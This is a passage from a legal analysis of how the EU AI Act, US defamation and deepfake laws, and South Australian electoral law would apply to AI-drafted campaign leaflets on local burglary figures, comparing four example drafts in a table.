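This rule comes closer than any other here to the philosophers' definitions. Its second condition resembles Goodin's idea of influence that goes against what a person would otherwise have chosen. The rule also covers effects as well as aims, which avoids part of the dispute about whether manipulation must be intended.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI is hard to apply to elections because it requires significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harm to health and finances in particular, and a manipulated vote isn't obviously either. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude "lawful persuasion", which can appeal to emotion as long as it is open and accurate. A fundraising chatbot that frightened a confused pensioner into donating her savings could well break the ban, but a leaflet that moved a few hundred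 votes almost certainly wouldn't.

**The disclosure duty.** Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. It is debatable whether a leaflet written to win votes is meant to "inform", but one full of police figures is at least presented as informative. The amendment did not change this duty. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

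A deployer is exempt from this duty if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions are necessary. If the challenger reads the draft, approves it and publishes it under their own name, the leaflet needs no AI label. It does need one if a volunteer sends the file to the printer unopened, even if the text is draft A.

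The exception assigns responsibility to the user. A campaign can tell readers that a machine wrote the text, or it can have someone review the text and take responsibility for it. The second option is more useful to voters, because they can hold a candidate to account but can't act on knowing that a model wrote a leaflet. It also gives the campaign a reason to record who approved each message, since it would otherwise have trouble proving that anyone did.

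The exception's weakness is that it doesn't require the reviewer to compare a quotation with its source or look for a missing figure. A campaign manager could glance at draft D for ten seconds and claim to have reviewed it, and one who notices the missing clause but prints the quotation anyway has certainly reviewed it. The exception also covers only text, so a campaign has to disclose a deepfake video however carefully its staff reviewed it, though the requirements are lighter for obvious satire.

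The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters don't directly encounter, such as software that plans canvassing routes. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible.

A campaign chatbot that talks to voters seems to fall clearly into this category. A drafting tool is a less clear case, because voters read its words only after a person has selected and approved them. There is a stronger argument for excluding a general chatbot, because its developer didn't intend it for winning votes, even if the challenger did. The companies now have until December 2027 to work out whether their systems are covered.

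### Which drafts the laws would touch

Suppose Alder City could be in any of these places, and the challenger publishes each draft as a printed leaflet.

| Law | A: victim's story, all three figures | B: "up 32% since 2021" | C: "Will your home be next?" | D: "We could cut night patrols" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defamation | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| South Australia's section 113 | No, if the story is true | Probably not | No | Possibly |
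| US deepfake laws | No | No | No | No |
| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsor's name and label | The same | The same | The same |
| AI Act, manipulation ban | No | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| AI Act, disclosure of AI text | Only if nobody reviewed it and took responsibility | The same | The same, if it counts as informing anyone | The same |

The high-risk rules aren't in the table because they apply to the tool and not to a particular draft.

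Draft D is the only draft whose content might be illegal. A US libel claim would probably fail, because the view that the leaflet attributes to Lind is too ordinary to be defamatory. In South Australia, the challenger would argue that the quotation is accurate, since Lind spoke those five words. The commissioner could answer that printing the line beside Lind's name presents it as Lind's view, when Lind's view is the opposite. That is the better reading, but a court would have to accept it beyond reasonable doubt.

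Draft C states no fact, so laws against false statements of fact don't apply to it. Draft B is legal nearly everywhere because its number is right. If the challenger asked the tool for "something stronger" and got back "Burglary worse than ever", that claim would be false, because the police recorded 400 burglaries in 2019 and 330 last year. South Australia's law would probably apply to it, as it did to the ambulance advertisement.
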